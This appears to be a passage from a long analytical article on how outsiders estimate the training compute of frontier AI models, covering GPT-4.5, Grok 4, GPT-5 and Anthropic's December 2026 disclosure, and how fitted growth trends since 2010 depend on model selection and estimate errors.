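The same discussion is the best source on GPT-4.5. The supercomputing engineer Glenn Lockwood published annotated extracts in which Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the team needed more compute than before and that it "was not available as part of one cluster". OpenAI trained the model across several clusters, so the size of a single machine doesn't set an upper limit on the chip count, as Microsoft's supercomputer does for GPT-3. Tootoonchian described the goal as another tenfold jump. If he meant raw operations, and GPT-4 took 2e25, then GPT-4.5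 took about 2e26.

The extracts also show why a standard utilisation figure may not fit a run of this kind. Early on, the team's status tracker showed an estimated training time of around two years. The estimate fell to a practical length as the engineers fixed faults during the run. The chips must have worked much less efficiently at the start than at the end, and only OpenAI knows their average utilisation.

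xAI has disclosed where it trained its models but not how much compute they took. It trained Grok 3 on Colossus, its cluster in Memphis, and described the compute as ten times that of earlier leading models. For Grok 4 it extended the reinforcement learning of Grok 3's reasoning version until that stage was about as large as pre-training. The two models' totals therefore probably overlap, and adding them together would count the same pre-training twice.

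Epoch AI estimates Grok 4's training compute at about 5e26 FLOP, and a year after the model's release it still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. Either nobody had completed a larger run by then, or whoever did had not disclosed enough for outsiders to estimate its compute. Estimates for Grok 4 vary widely. Transformer mentions suggestions that xAI had completed a run of 1e27 FLOP, which it considers dubious, and other suggestions that the figure was closer to 1e26.

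### Working back from clusters, bills and prices

When a developer discloses neither the total compute nor the figures needed to calculate it, outsiders have to rely on what else they can observe. If they know the cluster and roughly how long the run took, they can use the hardware formula. Llama 3.1 shows how this tends to go wrong. In March 2024 Meta announced two clusters of 24,576 H100s each. Someone who knew the run took 78 days and assumed it filled one cluster at 40% utilisation would have estimated 6.6e25 FLOP, or 1.7 times the true figure. Assuming it filled both clusters would have given 3.5 times the true figure.

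Outsiders can also estimate a run's compute from its cost. At 40% utilisation, a run of 1e26 FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at DeepSeek's $2 an hour. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. At $2 an hour, that would pay for 3.6e26 FLOP, reasonably close to the estimate of 5e26. The agreement is weak evidence, because outsiders often calculate a run's cost from its estimated compute. For GPT-4.5, the article uses $200 million in an example, but a note gives an expected cost slightly below Grok 4's. These costs correspond to about 1.4e26 to 3.6e26 FLOP, which is compatible with a tenfold increase over GPT-4.

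A company's total bill is much less informative. Josh You of Epoch AI reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic's bill for compute and infrastructure was almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A run of 1e26 FLOP, at $140 million, would be 1.4% of that quarter's bill. If half the money went on research and development, and a tenth of that half on final training runs (about the share Denain and Wu found for OpenAI in 2024), final runs would cost $500 million a quarter. That would pay for one model at 3.6e26 FLOP or a dozen at 3e25, and the bill doesn't show which.

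The most indirect method starts from the price that a developer charges for using a model. It takes several steps:

1. Subtract the developer's assumed profit margin from the price per token to get the cost per token.
2. Divide the hourly cost of a chip by the cost per token. This gives the number of tokens a chip processes in an hour.
3. Divide the operations the chip performs in an hour, at an assumed utilisation, by that number. A forward pass takes two operations per active parameter, so half of the result is the number of active parameters.
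4. Assume a ratio of training tokens to active parameters, and apply the usual formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × (tokens per parameter) × (active parameters)²

If a developer charges $5 per million tokens for a hypothetical model and its margin is 80%, processing those tokens costs $1, so a chip that costs $2 an hour must process 2 million tokens an hour. An H100 at 40% utilisation performs 1.4e18 operations an hour, or 7.1e11 per token. At two operations per active parameter per token, the model would have about 360 billion active parameters. If it was trained on 60 tokens per parameter, its training compute would be 4.6e25 FLOP.

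The last step squares the number of parameters, which makes the method sensitive to errors. If the margin were 90% instead of 80%, the model would have half as many parameters and a quarter of the training compute. A twofold error in utilisation also changes the result fourfold. With the two formulas for documented runs, doubling one input only doubles the result. The method also simplifies the cost of serving a model, because the speed of a chip's memory, rather than its arithmetic, often limits how fast it generates text.

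The ratio of tokens to parameters is no easier to guess. Among the documented models, PaLM had 1.4 training tokens per parameter, Llama 3.1 405B had 39, and DeepSeek-V3 had 400 per active parameter. Mixtures of experts generally need more tokens per active parameter than dense models, which explains part of the spread. Someone who knew DeepSeek-V3's exact size but assumed 60 tokens per active parameter would have estimated 4.9e23 FLOP, less than a sixth of the true figure.

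GPT-4.5 offers a test of the method on a closed model. According to Lockwood, OpenAI charged $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens for it, while GPT-4o, its main model at the time, cost $5 and $15. If prices were proportional to size, GPT-4.5 would have 10 to 15 times as many active parameters, and with the same ratio of tokens to parameters it would have taken 100 to 225 times as much compute. Even if GPT-4o took only 1e25 FLOP, half of GPT-4's total, GPT-4.5 would have taken between 1e27 and 2.3e27. That is hard to believe, because Josh You told Transformer that a run of 1e27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 GPUs and probably more. He estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 in total at the time, many of them serving customers. The method overshoots OpenAI's stated aim of a tenfold jump by a factor of five to eleven. Most likely OpenAI trained GPT-4o on far more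 tokens per parameter than GPT-4.5, or charged a different margin, or both.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Epoch AI concluded, partly by inference, that GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. It estimated GPT-5's size from the model's price and speed and from industry norms, then assumed that reinforcement learning used 10% to 200% as much compute as pre-training. Its best guess was about 5e25 FLOP in total, compared with about 2e25 for GPT-4 and more than 1e26 for GPT-4.5.

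The assumed range for reinforcement learning puts total compute at 1.1 to 3 times the pre-training compute, so this assumption alone makes the total uncertain by a factor of 2.7. The ranking of the two models is more certain. Even if reinforcement learning used twice as much compute as pre-training, GPT-5 would have used more compute than GPT-4.5 only if its pre-training took more than a third of GPT-4.5's total. With GPT-4.5 at 2e26, that is nearly 7e25, which is more than Epoch AI's best guess for GPT-5's whole run.

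Epoch AI also offers an explanation for why OpenAI would train a newer model with less compute. Until 2024, developers typically used about a hundred times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. Then they developed the reinforcement learning methods behind "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute now helped at least as much as tripling pre-training compute, and cost far less because the starting amount was small. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the new methods let developers cut pre-training compute about tenfold without losing performance. In its example, $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training achieve what had previously taken $200 million and $2 million. The tenfold figure comes from limited data and varies with the benchmark.

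OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But reinforcement learning requires many trial runs and carefully made training tasks, and both take longer with a larger model because it attempts the tasks more slowly. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI concludes that OpenAI did as much post-training on a smaller model as it had time for.

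In September 2025 Epoch AI predicted that this would not last, and that GPT-6 would probably take more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, post-training compute was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate it would soon be close to the amount used in pre-training, and tripling post-training compute would then roughly triple the cost of the whole run. OpenAI was also adding chips quickly. Epoch AI gave reasons the prediction might be wrong, including a shortage of good training data and of tasks for reinforcement learning.

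OpenAI has since released several GPT-6 models, but the evidence it has published on them doesn't settle the question. In November 2026 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the pre-training loss of its models, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the loss on OpenAI's own code fell from 0.876 for GPT-4.5 to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The evaluation organisation METR found that OpenAI's loss had fallen 4 to 10 times faster since early 2026 than before. More compute could explain both findings, but so could better algorithms or data.

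### Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic gave its first general account of how much compute it had used to train its recent models. The account came in an article on ways of measuring AI progress that Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, wrote in reply to Pachocki. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 1e26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of capability, and that many took considerably less. He added that public estimates had typically been too high.

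Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same statement on the social network X that day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises his reasons. AI companies usually keep such figures secret from competitors, and McCandlish accepted that disclosure would put Anthropic at some disadvantage, but he thought the matter had become too important for secrecy. He also said that Anthropic could not see other developers' data but believed it trained more efficiently than they did. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, reports McCandlish's later clarification that the totals include post-training. The most obvious explanation for higher estimates, that Anthropic's totals left out post-training, is therefore ruled out.

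Kaplan attributes most of the growth in capability in recent years to rapid improvements in algorithms. According to 机器之心, he thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 1e26 FLOP in a single run, and without slowing its research. He still called compute perhaps the most important resource in AI research, since experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning all consume large amounts of it. A single run of that size would be a very small part of Anthropic's spending, which fits his account.

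A training run of 1e26 FLOP requires a modest number of chips by 2026 standards. At 40% utilisation, 25,000 H100s would complete it in about 117 days. OpenAI reportedly used the same number of slower A100s for nearly as long to train GPT-4 in 2022. A run with a lot of reinforcement learning would have lower utilisation and need more time or more chips, but still far fewer than the hundreds of thousands that the largest companies now operate.

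The disclosure covers only "most" models, and the exceptions could well be the largest ones. Anthropic released several sizes of model in 2026, and the small ones alone could make up much of a majority. Kaplan and McCandlish said that some models under the limit advanced the frontier, but they did not name them or give totals for individual models. An upper limit also can't serve as a data point in a trend, because a model "under 1e26" might have taken 9e25 or 2e25.

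It is also unclear what counts as one model's training. Anthropic published the same pre-training loss, 0.279, for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, which suggests that all three share one pre-training run. When several releases share a base, each model's total should include all of the base's compute, and counting only from the previous release would give a figure that is far too low. The EU's definition includes compute used for synthetic data, so a total that left it out would be lower than the one the Commission would ask for.

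The figure also makes Anthropic look good, since it implies that the company has better algorithms than its competitors. But McCandlish used it to argue for a lower legal threshold that would cover more of Anthropic's own models, so it is unlikely to be invented. There is little reason to doubt the statement, but it applies only to Anthropic. If Anthropic is more efficient than its rivals, estimates for the rivals' models may be less inflated.

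### A test of price-based estimates

Vladimir Nesov, who writes about AI hardware on LessWrong, had published unusually explicit estimates for Anthropic's models, and he revised them within a day of the disclosure, in a reply to backslashN. He had thought that the models of the Claude Opus 4 series started from a pre-training run of 3e26 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic, on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. Three months at 40% utilisation reproduce this figure:

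50,000 × 2e15 FLOP/s × 7.8e6 seconds × 0.4 ≈ 3e26 FLOP

At 120 training tokens per active parameter, a run of that size suits a model with about 650 billion active parameters. Nesov found that this size fitted Anthropic's price for Opus and its reported profit margin if the chips serving the model ran at 60–70% utilisation.

Nesov took the disclosure to mean that some Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, were below 1e26 FLOP. Cutting the compute to a quarter at the same ratio of tokens to parameters would halve the model's size. Serving a model that small would be so cheap that Anthropic's profit margin would be too high, unless the serving chips ran at only about 30% utilization. He therefore changed several assumptions at once.

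| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| H100s (or equivalent) in the run | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Training tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Utilisation when serving the model | 60–70% | about 40% |
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Pre-training compute, over three months at 40% | 3e26 | 8e25 |

The old and new versions of the estimate are both internally consistent, and both fit the prices. The method's main weakness is that prices and profit margins constrain only a combination of size and efficiency, so the estimate can change by a factor of four without contradicting them. Nesov chose assumptions that would put the new figure below 1e26, so it doesn't confirm the disclosure, and further news could change it again.

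If Anthropic's disclosure covers the models he has in mind, his original estimate was too high by a factor of at least three. He doesn't think it covers all of them. He thinks the disclosure is compatible with higher totals for Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Anthropic's largest models, and probably for Opus 5.5. He considers 3e26 FLOP possible for Fable 5. If he is right, Anthropic's largest training runs are still growing, and the disclosure describes the tier below them.

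### How far to trust the estimates

An error of a factor of three or four is not large for this field. On Epoch AI's scale, an estimate like Nesov's original one would be "likely" at best, a rating that allows for an error of a factor of 10 either way. The disclosure therefore gives no reason to think such intervals are too narrow.

A more serious problem is that several common mistakes lead outsiders to overestimate compute, so the errors don't largely cancel across a dataset of many models as random errors would. Outsiders tend to know the size of the cluster but not how much of it the run used, the peak period of training but not the downtime, and the company's total spending but not the share for one model. They also overestimate compute when they infer it from a model's abilities and its developer is more efficient than the ones they compare it with.

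Training efficiency can differ greatly between models. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), published in September, reports that the start-up's own model matched the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro at predicting text with about a fiftieth of the compute. The ratio of DeepSeek's compute to Magic's varies with the kind of text, from 45 on research papers and 48 on private code to 127 on mathematical reasoning. Against Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, the ratio ranges from 15 on mathematics to 47 on code. Magic puts its model's training compute at 1.6e23 FLOP, around half of GPT-3's, and the cost at about $500,000. These are a company's measurements of its own product, and predicting text well is only part of what makes a model useful. But if the true advantage is even a quarter of what Magic reports, an outsider who inferred the compute from the model's performance would be wrong by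 a factor of ten.

When a developer discloses nothing about a model, an outside estimate of its training compute can reasonably be trusted to within about a factor of ten, though it is probably too high. That is precise enough to distinguish a model like GPT-4 from one like GPT-3, but usually not to rank two frontier models from the same year. GPT-5 and GPT-4.5 are an exception, because OpenAI's staff described the scale of GPT-4.5 and several other considerations support the same ranking. Chip counts are less certain than compute estimates, because developers have published hardly any training durations or utilisation figures for closed models released since GPT-4.

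### The largest and the most capable models

While developers all scaled up in much the same way, the model with the most training compute was usually the best. OpenAI's models show how this changed. The table gives each model's pre-training loss on OpenAI's code and its score on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. 机器之心 reports both figures. Lower losses and higher scores are better.

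| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, so most of the difference in their scores must come from what OpenAI did after pre-training. GPT-4.5 had by far the best pre-training of the four but scored 12 points below o3. Epoch AI noticed the same pattern across developers in 2025. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models, including o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, or under about 6e25 FLOP. Over the same period, the training compute of the largest models grew about fivefold a year. Some of those models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, were not clearly better than their smaller competitors. According to Transformer, Grok 4 wasn't either, although xAI had pre-trained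 it on more data than anyone had used before.

Anthropic's disclosure extends the pattern into 2026. Some of that year's frontier-advancing models were trained with less than a fifth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4, released in summer 2025. A list of the largest training runs would therefore now differ considerably from a list of the most capable models, and a growth rate measured on the largest runs may not apply to the most capable models.

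## Fitted trends in training compute since 2010

Published growth rates for training compute come from lines fitted to databases of models. They range from more than 11x a year, in a 2018 OpenAI analysis, to about 2x a year, which Epoch AI found in 2022 for the largest models. Most later figures are between 4x and 5x. Much of the spread comes from the choice of models and start date, and from the estimates for a few very large runs, though the pace also changed over the period.

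### Fitting a line

If training compute grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year. A researcher therefore plots the logarithm of each model's compute against its publication date and finds the straight line that lies closest to the points:

log₁₀(training compute) = a + b × (date in years)

The slope b is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, and the yearly growth factor is 10 to the power b. With only two models, the fitted line passes through both. AlexNet took about 4.7e17 FLOP in September 2012 and GPT-3 took 3.1e23 in May 2020, a gain of 5.8 orders of magnitude in 7.7 years. That makes b about 0.76 and the yearly growth factor about 5.8.

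The hundreds of models scatter widely around the fitted line. In 2023, Epoch AI's list of notable models ranges from 4.9e16 FLOP for PeptideBERT, a biology model, to 5e25 FLOP for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, about a billion times as much. A line fitted to the whole list since 2010 accounts for 60% of the variation in the logarithm of compute. It shows how compute has grown for the typical model but predicts the compute of any single model poorly.

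Researchers usually calculate the confidence interval with the bootstrap method. They draw a random sample the same size as the dataset, with repeats allowed, fit a new line to it, and do this about a thousand times. The interval is the range covered by the middle 90% or 95% of the slopes. In its 2022 study, Epoch AI also multiplied each estimate by a random factor between ½ and 2 in every round to allow for errors in the estimates.

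Such an interval shows how much the slope depends on which models are in the data. It doesn't account for errors that push many estimates in the same direction, or for a selection rule that excludes one kind of model. Epoch AI states that its latest fit for notable models assumes unbiased estimates.

A model near the start or end of the period can change the slope of the fitted line a good deal, while one in the middle mainly shifts the whole line up or down. A single huge run at the end of a short period can therefore make growth look much faster, as happened in 2018.

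### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time

The first widely cited fit appeared in OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). OpenAI selected 15 well-known systems that had used a lot of compute for their time and had enough published detail for an estimate. It counted operations where it could and otherwise used the hardware formula, usually with an assumed utilisation of 33%. It aimed for estimates correct to within a factor of 2 to 3. For AlexNet, the two methods agreed to within 10%.

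OpenAI's estimate for Google's translation system GNMT was more speculative. The production version used 100 to 1,000 times as much data as the version with published details, but passed through it once instead of ten times, so its training took roughly 10 to 100 times as much compute. OpenAI therefore multiplied its result for the published version by 32, approximately the geometric mean of 10 and 100.

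In the trend fitted to the 15 systems, training compute doubled every 3.4 months, growing 11.5x a year. The accompanying chart, *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, showed a 300,000-fold increase in about five years. OpenAI later added systems from 1959 to 2012, for which the doubling time was about two years.

To see how the 2018 rate held up, one can extend it from AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017. At 300,000 times AlexNet's compute, it took about 1.5e23 FLOP. GPT-3 appeared 31 months later, which is time for 9.2 doublings:

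1.5e23 × 2^9.2 ≈ 9e25 FLOP

GPT-3 took 3.14e23 FLOP, only about twice AlphaGo Zero's total, so the extrapolation was too high by a factor of about 280. By Epoch AI's estimates, no model exceeded 9e25 FLOP until Grok 3 in February 2025. OpenAI had warned that past trends could not show how long the growth would last, but it also thought it would be a mistake to be confident that it would stop soon.

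One reason for the miss is the short period. In 2022, Epoch AI fitted its own dataset for the same years, with 31 systems instead of 15, and found nearly the same doubling time, 3.7 months, so more data from those years didn't help. It found 4.5 months for December 2017 to February 2022, but 5.7 months for both periods together. The combined trend is slower than either separate trend because the first fitted line ends at about 1e21 FLOP and the second starts at about 5e19, twenty times lower.

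The years after 2012 were also unusual because researchers could greatly increase training compute just by using hardware that already existed. By OpenAI's account, most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs, and the large ones from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. Epoch AI suggested in 2024 that such increases became harder beyond about 1e22 FLOP, when developers needed large dedicated clusters, though it was not confident in this explanation.

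The other main reason is AlphaGo Zero. Epoch AI now lists it at 6.5e20 FLOP, about 1/230 of OpenAI's figure. The 64 GPUs that trained the network would have performed almost exactly that many operations in their 40 days if each ran at 3 trillion operations per second, a plausible speed for the time. Epoch AI's figure therefore probably leaves out the chips that played the games. Whether to count them is a matter of definition, but the choice affects the growth rate. Between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero, compute grew 12x a year by OpenAI's figure and 4.2x a year by Epoch AI's.

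Refitting OpenAI's 15 systems with the figures now in Epoch AI's list gives a doubling time of about 4.6 months. The list omits the speech recogniser DeepSpeech2, so this calculation keeps OpenAI's figure for it. Restoring just OpenAI's figure for AlphaGo Zero shortens the doubling time to 4.0 months. Extending the 3.4-month rate from Epoch AI's lower figure for AlphaGo Zero happens to give 3.8e23 FLOP for May 2020, close to GPT-3's total. This match isn't evidence for the 3.4-month rate, because that rate depended on OpenAI's higher figure.

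### A separate trend for the largest models

Epoch AI's 2022 study, led by Jaime Sevilla, covered 123 systems published since 1952. Each system had to advance the state of the art and also be highly cited, historically important or in notable use. The researchers relied on their own judgement for papers from 2020 onwards, which were too recent to have gathered many citations.

Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months, with a 95% interval of 17 to 29 months. This is close to Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. From 2010 to early 2022, based on 98 systems, training compute doubled every 5.6 months, with an interval of 5.0 to 6.2, or grew 4.4x a year. Starting the fit in 2012, the year of AlexNet, gives almost the same result.

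Sevilla and colleagues also had to explain why others had found such different rates. One extension of OpenAI's dataset had shown a doubling time of more than two years between 2018 and 2020. They proposed that a second trend had begun in late 2015 with AlphaGo, when large companies started to spend far more on a few prominent projects. Training compute for other systems continued to double about every six months. An analysis that mixed the two groups would show very fast growth up to 2017, as the large projects arrived, and hardly any just afterwards.

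A system counted as large-scale if the logarithm of its training compute was at least 0.76 standard deviations above the average for systems published within two years of it. If the standard deviation was two orders of magnitude, for example, a system needed about 33 times the group's typical compute to qualify. Among the 19 systems that qualified, training compute grew 2.2x a year, doubling every 10.7 months, with a wide interval of 7.9 to 25.6 months for the doubling time.

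The evidence for a separate trend among the large systems is weak, and the researchers were not confident in it. They picked out these systems by eye, then chose a threshold that selected the same ones. Lower thresholds gave similar growth rates, so the slope doesn't depend on the exact cut-off, but this doesn't show that there are two distinct groups. They suggested that the slower growth of the large systems could be due to the chip shortage of 2020–22, engineering difficulties, budget limits or undisclosed models, but acknowledged that it might just be noise.

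AlphaGo Zero probably contributed here too, in the opposite direction. Its high value makes OpenAI's line steeper because it falls near the end of OpenAI's period, but it makes the line for the large-scale systems flatter because it falls near the beginning of that series.

GPT-4 came out about a year after the study and 33.6 months after GPT-3, which allows a rough test of both trends. The trend for all systems, with a doubling time of 5.6 months, gives six doublings over that period and 2.0e25 FLOP, which matches the usual estimate for GPT-4. The trend for large systems, with a doubling time of 10.7 months, gives about 2.8e24 FLOP, a seventh of the estimate.

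### Epoch AI's 2024 update

By May 2024, Epoch AI had 333 compute estimates for notable models since 2010, more than three times as many as before. It also simplified its definition of a frontier model to one in the top 10 by training compute when released, and fitted separate trends to several selections of models.

| Models | From (all to May 2024) | Growth factor per year | Confidence interval |
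|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models | 2010 | 4.1 | 3.7–4.6 |
| Top 10 at release | 2010 | 5.3 | 4.9–5.7 |
| Top 10 at release, without two AlphaGo versions | 2018 | 4.2 | 3.6–4.9 |
| Notable language models | June 2017 | 9.5 | 7.4–12.2 |
| Top 10 language models | mid-2020 | 5.0 | 3.1–7.3 |
| OpenAI's largest | Aug 2017 | 5.3 | 2.5–10.2 |
| Google DeepMind's largest | July 2012 | 4.9 | 3.8–6.1 |
| Meta's largest | July 2015 | 7.1 | 4.8–10.1 |

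Epoch AI summarised these results as growth of 4–5x a year, based on four groups of models: notable models, frontier models, top language models and the largest models of leading companies. The agreement between the groups gives the estimate some support, but they overlap a great deal. GPT-4, for instance, belongs to all four.

The highest rate, for notable language models, has much the same explanation as OpenAI's 2018 result. In 2017 language models were small compared with the largest game-playing and image systems, and they grew quickly until they caught up around 2020. Extrapolating from their growth in those years would have greatly overestimated later growth. A fit to OpenAI's main GPT models alone gave 10.9x a year, but the interval ran from 4x to 63x because there were only five models.

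The estimated growth rate depends more on the type of rule used to select models than on the rule's exact cut-off. Defining the frontier as anything from the top 5 to the top 20 models gives growth of 5.2x to 5.4x a year since 2010. But when Epoch AI applied its 2022 rule for large-scale systems to the same data, it found 3.7x a year. Over five years, growth of 5.3x a year produces six times the increase that 3.7x does.

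The start date matters for a similar reason. For frontier models, a line that bends around 2018, with slower growth afterwards, fitted much better than a straight one, even after a penalty for the added complexity. Epoch AI left out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, which still had their old, high compute estimates. Including them lowered the estimate of recent growth from 4.2x to 3.3x a year. If the line could also jump at the bend, the estimate was 4.4x with the two programs and 4.8x without them. These two modelling choices, both defensible, gave recent rates from 3.3x to 4.8x a year.

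A later analysis of top-10 models since 2018 again gave growth of 4.2x a year, with 80% of bootstrap results between 3.7x and 4.6x. Epoch AI found little change when it used the top 5 or top 15 instead, or started in 2017 or 2019.

To check its summary of 4x to 5x growth a year, Epoch AI extrapolated from GPT-3 to March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. Growth of 4x a year gives 1e25 FLOP and 5x gives 3e25, which bracket the estimate for GPT-4. This is a fairly easy test because GPT-4 was already in the data. Using only models from before June 2020, Epoch AI found growth of 3.2x a year for notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. Extrapolating at those rates gives between 8e24 and 7e25 FLOP for the largest model of March 2023.

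Grok 4 is a proper test because xAI released it in July 2025, more than a year after the update's data ended. Extrapolating from GPT-3 gives 3.8e26 FLOP at 4x a year and 1.2e27 at 5x. Epoch AI's estimate of 5e26 corresponds to 4.2x a year, which is within the summary's range but near its lower end. xAI has not disclosed the run's compute, so this confirmation is only as reliable as the estimate.

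### The current figures and the models behind them

Epoch AI now gives separate growth rates for notable models and for the largest language models. Its headline figure for notable models since 2010 is 4.4x a year. The regression table published with it gives 4.7x, with a 90% interval of 4.3x to 5.2x, based on 428 models. The headline figure falls within that interval, but over ten years the higher rate implies almost twice as much growth.

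Training compute for frontier language models has grown 5x a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated on 5 November 2026. Elsewhere, Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x a year. A model counts as frontier here if it was among the top 5 language models by training compute when it was published.

The dashboard doesn't list the models behind the figure, but applying the top-5 rule to the language models in Epoch AI's list of notable models gives an approximate set. Between January 2020 and September 2025, when the list ends, 42 models qualify, only four of them from 2025. A line fitted to the 42 models gives growth of 4.8x a year, so they are probably close to the set Epoch AI used.

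| Model | Released | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Rank at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 (xAI) | Feb 2025 | 3.5e26 | 1 |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | Feb 2025 | 2.1e26 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Behemoth (Meta, preview) | Apr 2025 | 5.2e25 | 3 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 1 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at an estimated 3.3e25 FLOP, narrowly misses the top 5. GPT-5 is not on the list, but at Epoch AI's best guess of about 5e25 FLOP, it would have tied with Gemini 1.0 Ultra for fifth place. Small changes in an uncertain estimate can therefore decide whether a model is counted.

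The reconstructed set includes no models from 2026, and the official line may not be based on any either. Epoch AI estimates that compute has grown about 10,000-fold since 2020. At 5x a year, that much growth takes 5.7 years, so a line starting in early 2020 would end in late 2025. Continuing the line to November 2026 would give an increase of about 60,000-fold. This evidence is only suggestive because 10,000 is a round number, but "since 2020" does not establish that the rate held through 2026.

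The 42 models are also not fully independent, because some share a pre-training run. PaLM shares one with three models that Google built on it (Minerva, U-PaLM and Flan-PaLM), and Grok 3 and Grok 4 probably share another. A bootstrap that treats each model as a separate observation will make the interval too narrow.

The share of disclosed figures has fallen as well. Epoch AI's list doesn't mark which values are estimates, but OpenAI and xAI published no compute totals for Grok 3, GPT-4.5 or Grok 4, so at least three of the four 2025 values are outsiders' estimates. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI developed 13 of the 21 models in the set released since the start of 2023 and published no totals for any of them. *Research and Development*, from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training durations for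 several of their most resource-intensive systems.

### If the recent estimates are too high

Outsiders' errors tend to be overestimates, and Anthropic's disclosure of December 2026 suggests that some were too high by a factor of three or more. If every figure since 2020 were three times too high, correcting them would lower the line without changing its slope. But developers disclosed far more in 2020 than in 2025, so the errors are probably concentrated in the later years. Dividing different groups of estimates by three and refitting the line through the 42 models gives the following results.

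| Estimates that are three times too high | Growth factor per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| The four from 2025 | 4.3 | 5.7 |
| The 13 since 2023 from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI | 4.0 | 6.1 |
| All 21 since 2023 | 3.5 | 6.6 |
| All 42 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

The third row is the most realistic of the pessimistic cases, because it doesn't change the estimates for models from developers that published more. In that row, the growth rate falls to the bottom of Epoch AI's interval. Even in the fourth row, training compute grows 3.5x a year, far faster than Moore's law. Every row uses the same 42 models, although with lower estimates some would drop out of the top 5 and others would replace them.

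Training compute has therefore clearly grown several-fold a year since 2020, but the difference between 4x and 5x is smaller than the plausible error in the data. Without the 2025 models, the estimate is 4.5x a year, so the result doesn't depend on them alone.

### Models missing from the data

Missing estimates can distort the fitted trend, separately from errors in the estimates themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Models*, the page for its database of more than 3,500 models, states that its charts show only models for which it has an estimate of the relevant quantity. The fit for notable models likewise excludes any without a figure for training compute. If developers kept the largest runs secret more often than ordinary ones, the line would be too flat in recent years. It would be too steep if they disclosed large runs to impress the public but not efficient ones.

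Gaps in the notable models are harder to judge because there is no complete population to compare them with. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses the same data, notes that Epoch AI selects these models by hand rather than taking a census. In 2022 Epoch AI expected that adding less-cited papers in equal proportion across the years would lower the fitted trend line without changing its slope. It also recognised that such papers are easier to find for recent years, and that its preference for models considered notable probably favoured large, recent ones.

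Another weakness of the top-5 rule is that when a large model lacks an estimate, a smaller one takes its place. After Grok 4, fifth place in the reconstructed set was only 5e25 FLOP, the level Gemini 1.0 Ultra had reached in December 2023, so a 2026 model could enter the top 5 with a tenth of Grok 4's compute. The fitted line would be at about 9e26 FLOP by mid-2026. Adding two models of 1e26 FLOP from that time would lower the fitted growth from 4.8x to about 4.3x a year. Anthropic has disclosed only upper limits for its 2026 models, so they can't yet enter the fit, but estimates of around 1e26 FLOP would lower the slope.

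Tracking only the largest run avoids the problem of which models fill the lower places, but the result depends on one figure. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run, 14 months after its release. If the largest run had grown 4–5x a year since GPT-3, it would have reached between 2e27 and 8e27 FLOP by then, or 4 to 16 times the estimate for Grok 4. If nobody had completed a larger run, average growth since GPT-3 had fallen from 4.2x a year, measured to July 2025, to 3.2x. A single undisclosed run of 2e27 FLOP would raise it to 4x.

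## How much of the growth came from more chips

About two-fifths of the growth in the largest models' training compute since 2018 came from using more chips. A third came from longer training runs, and a little over a quarter came from faster chips. These shares come from a study in which Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each factor. They are averages over several years, and the shares of the growth from one particular run to another can be very different.

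### The split since 2018

Training compute is the product of chip count, speed per chip, training time and utilisation. Each factor's share of the growth is therefore the logarithm of how many times it grew, divided by the logarithm of how many times training compute grew.

Epoch AI analyzed 63 models released since 2018 that ranked in the top 10 by training compute when they were released, excluding those fine-tuned from an existing model. It fitted separate lines to the logarithms of chip count, speed and time against release date, using the models for which it had each figure. It then repeated the fits on 500 random resamples of the models.

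| Quantity | Growth factor per year | 80% interval | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|---|
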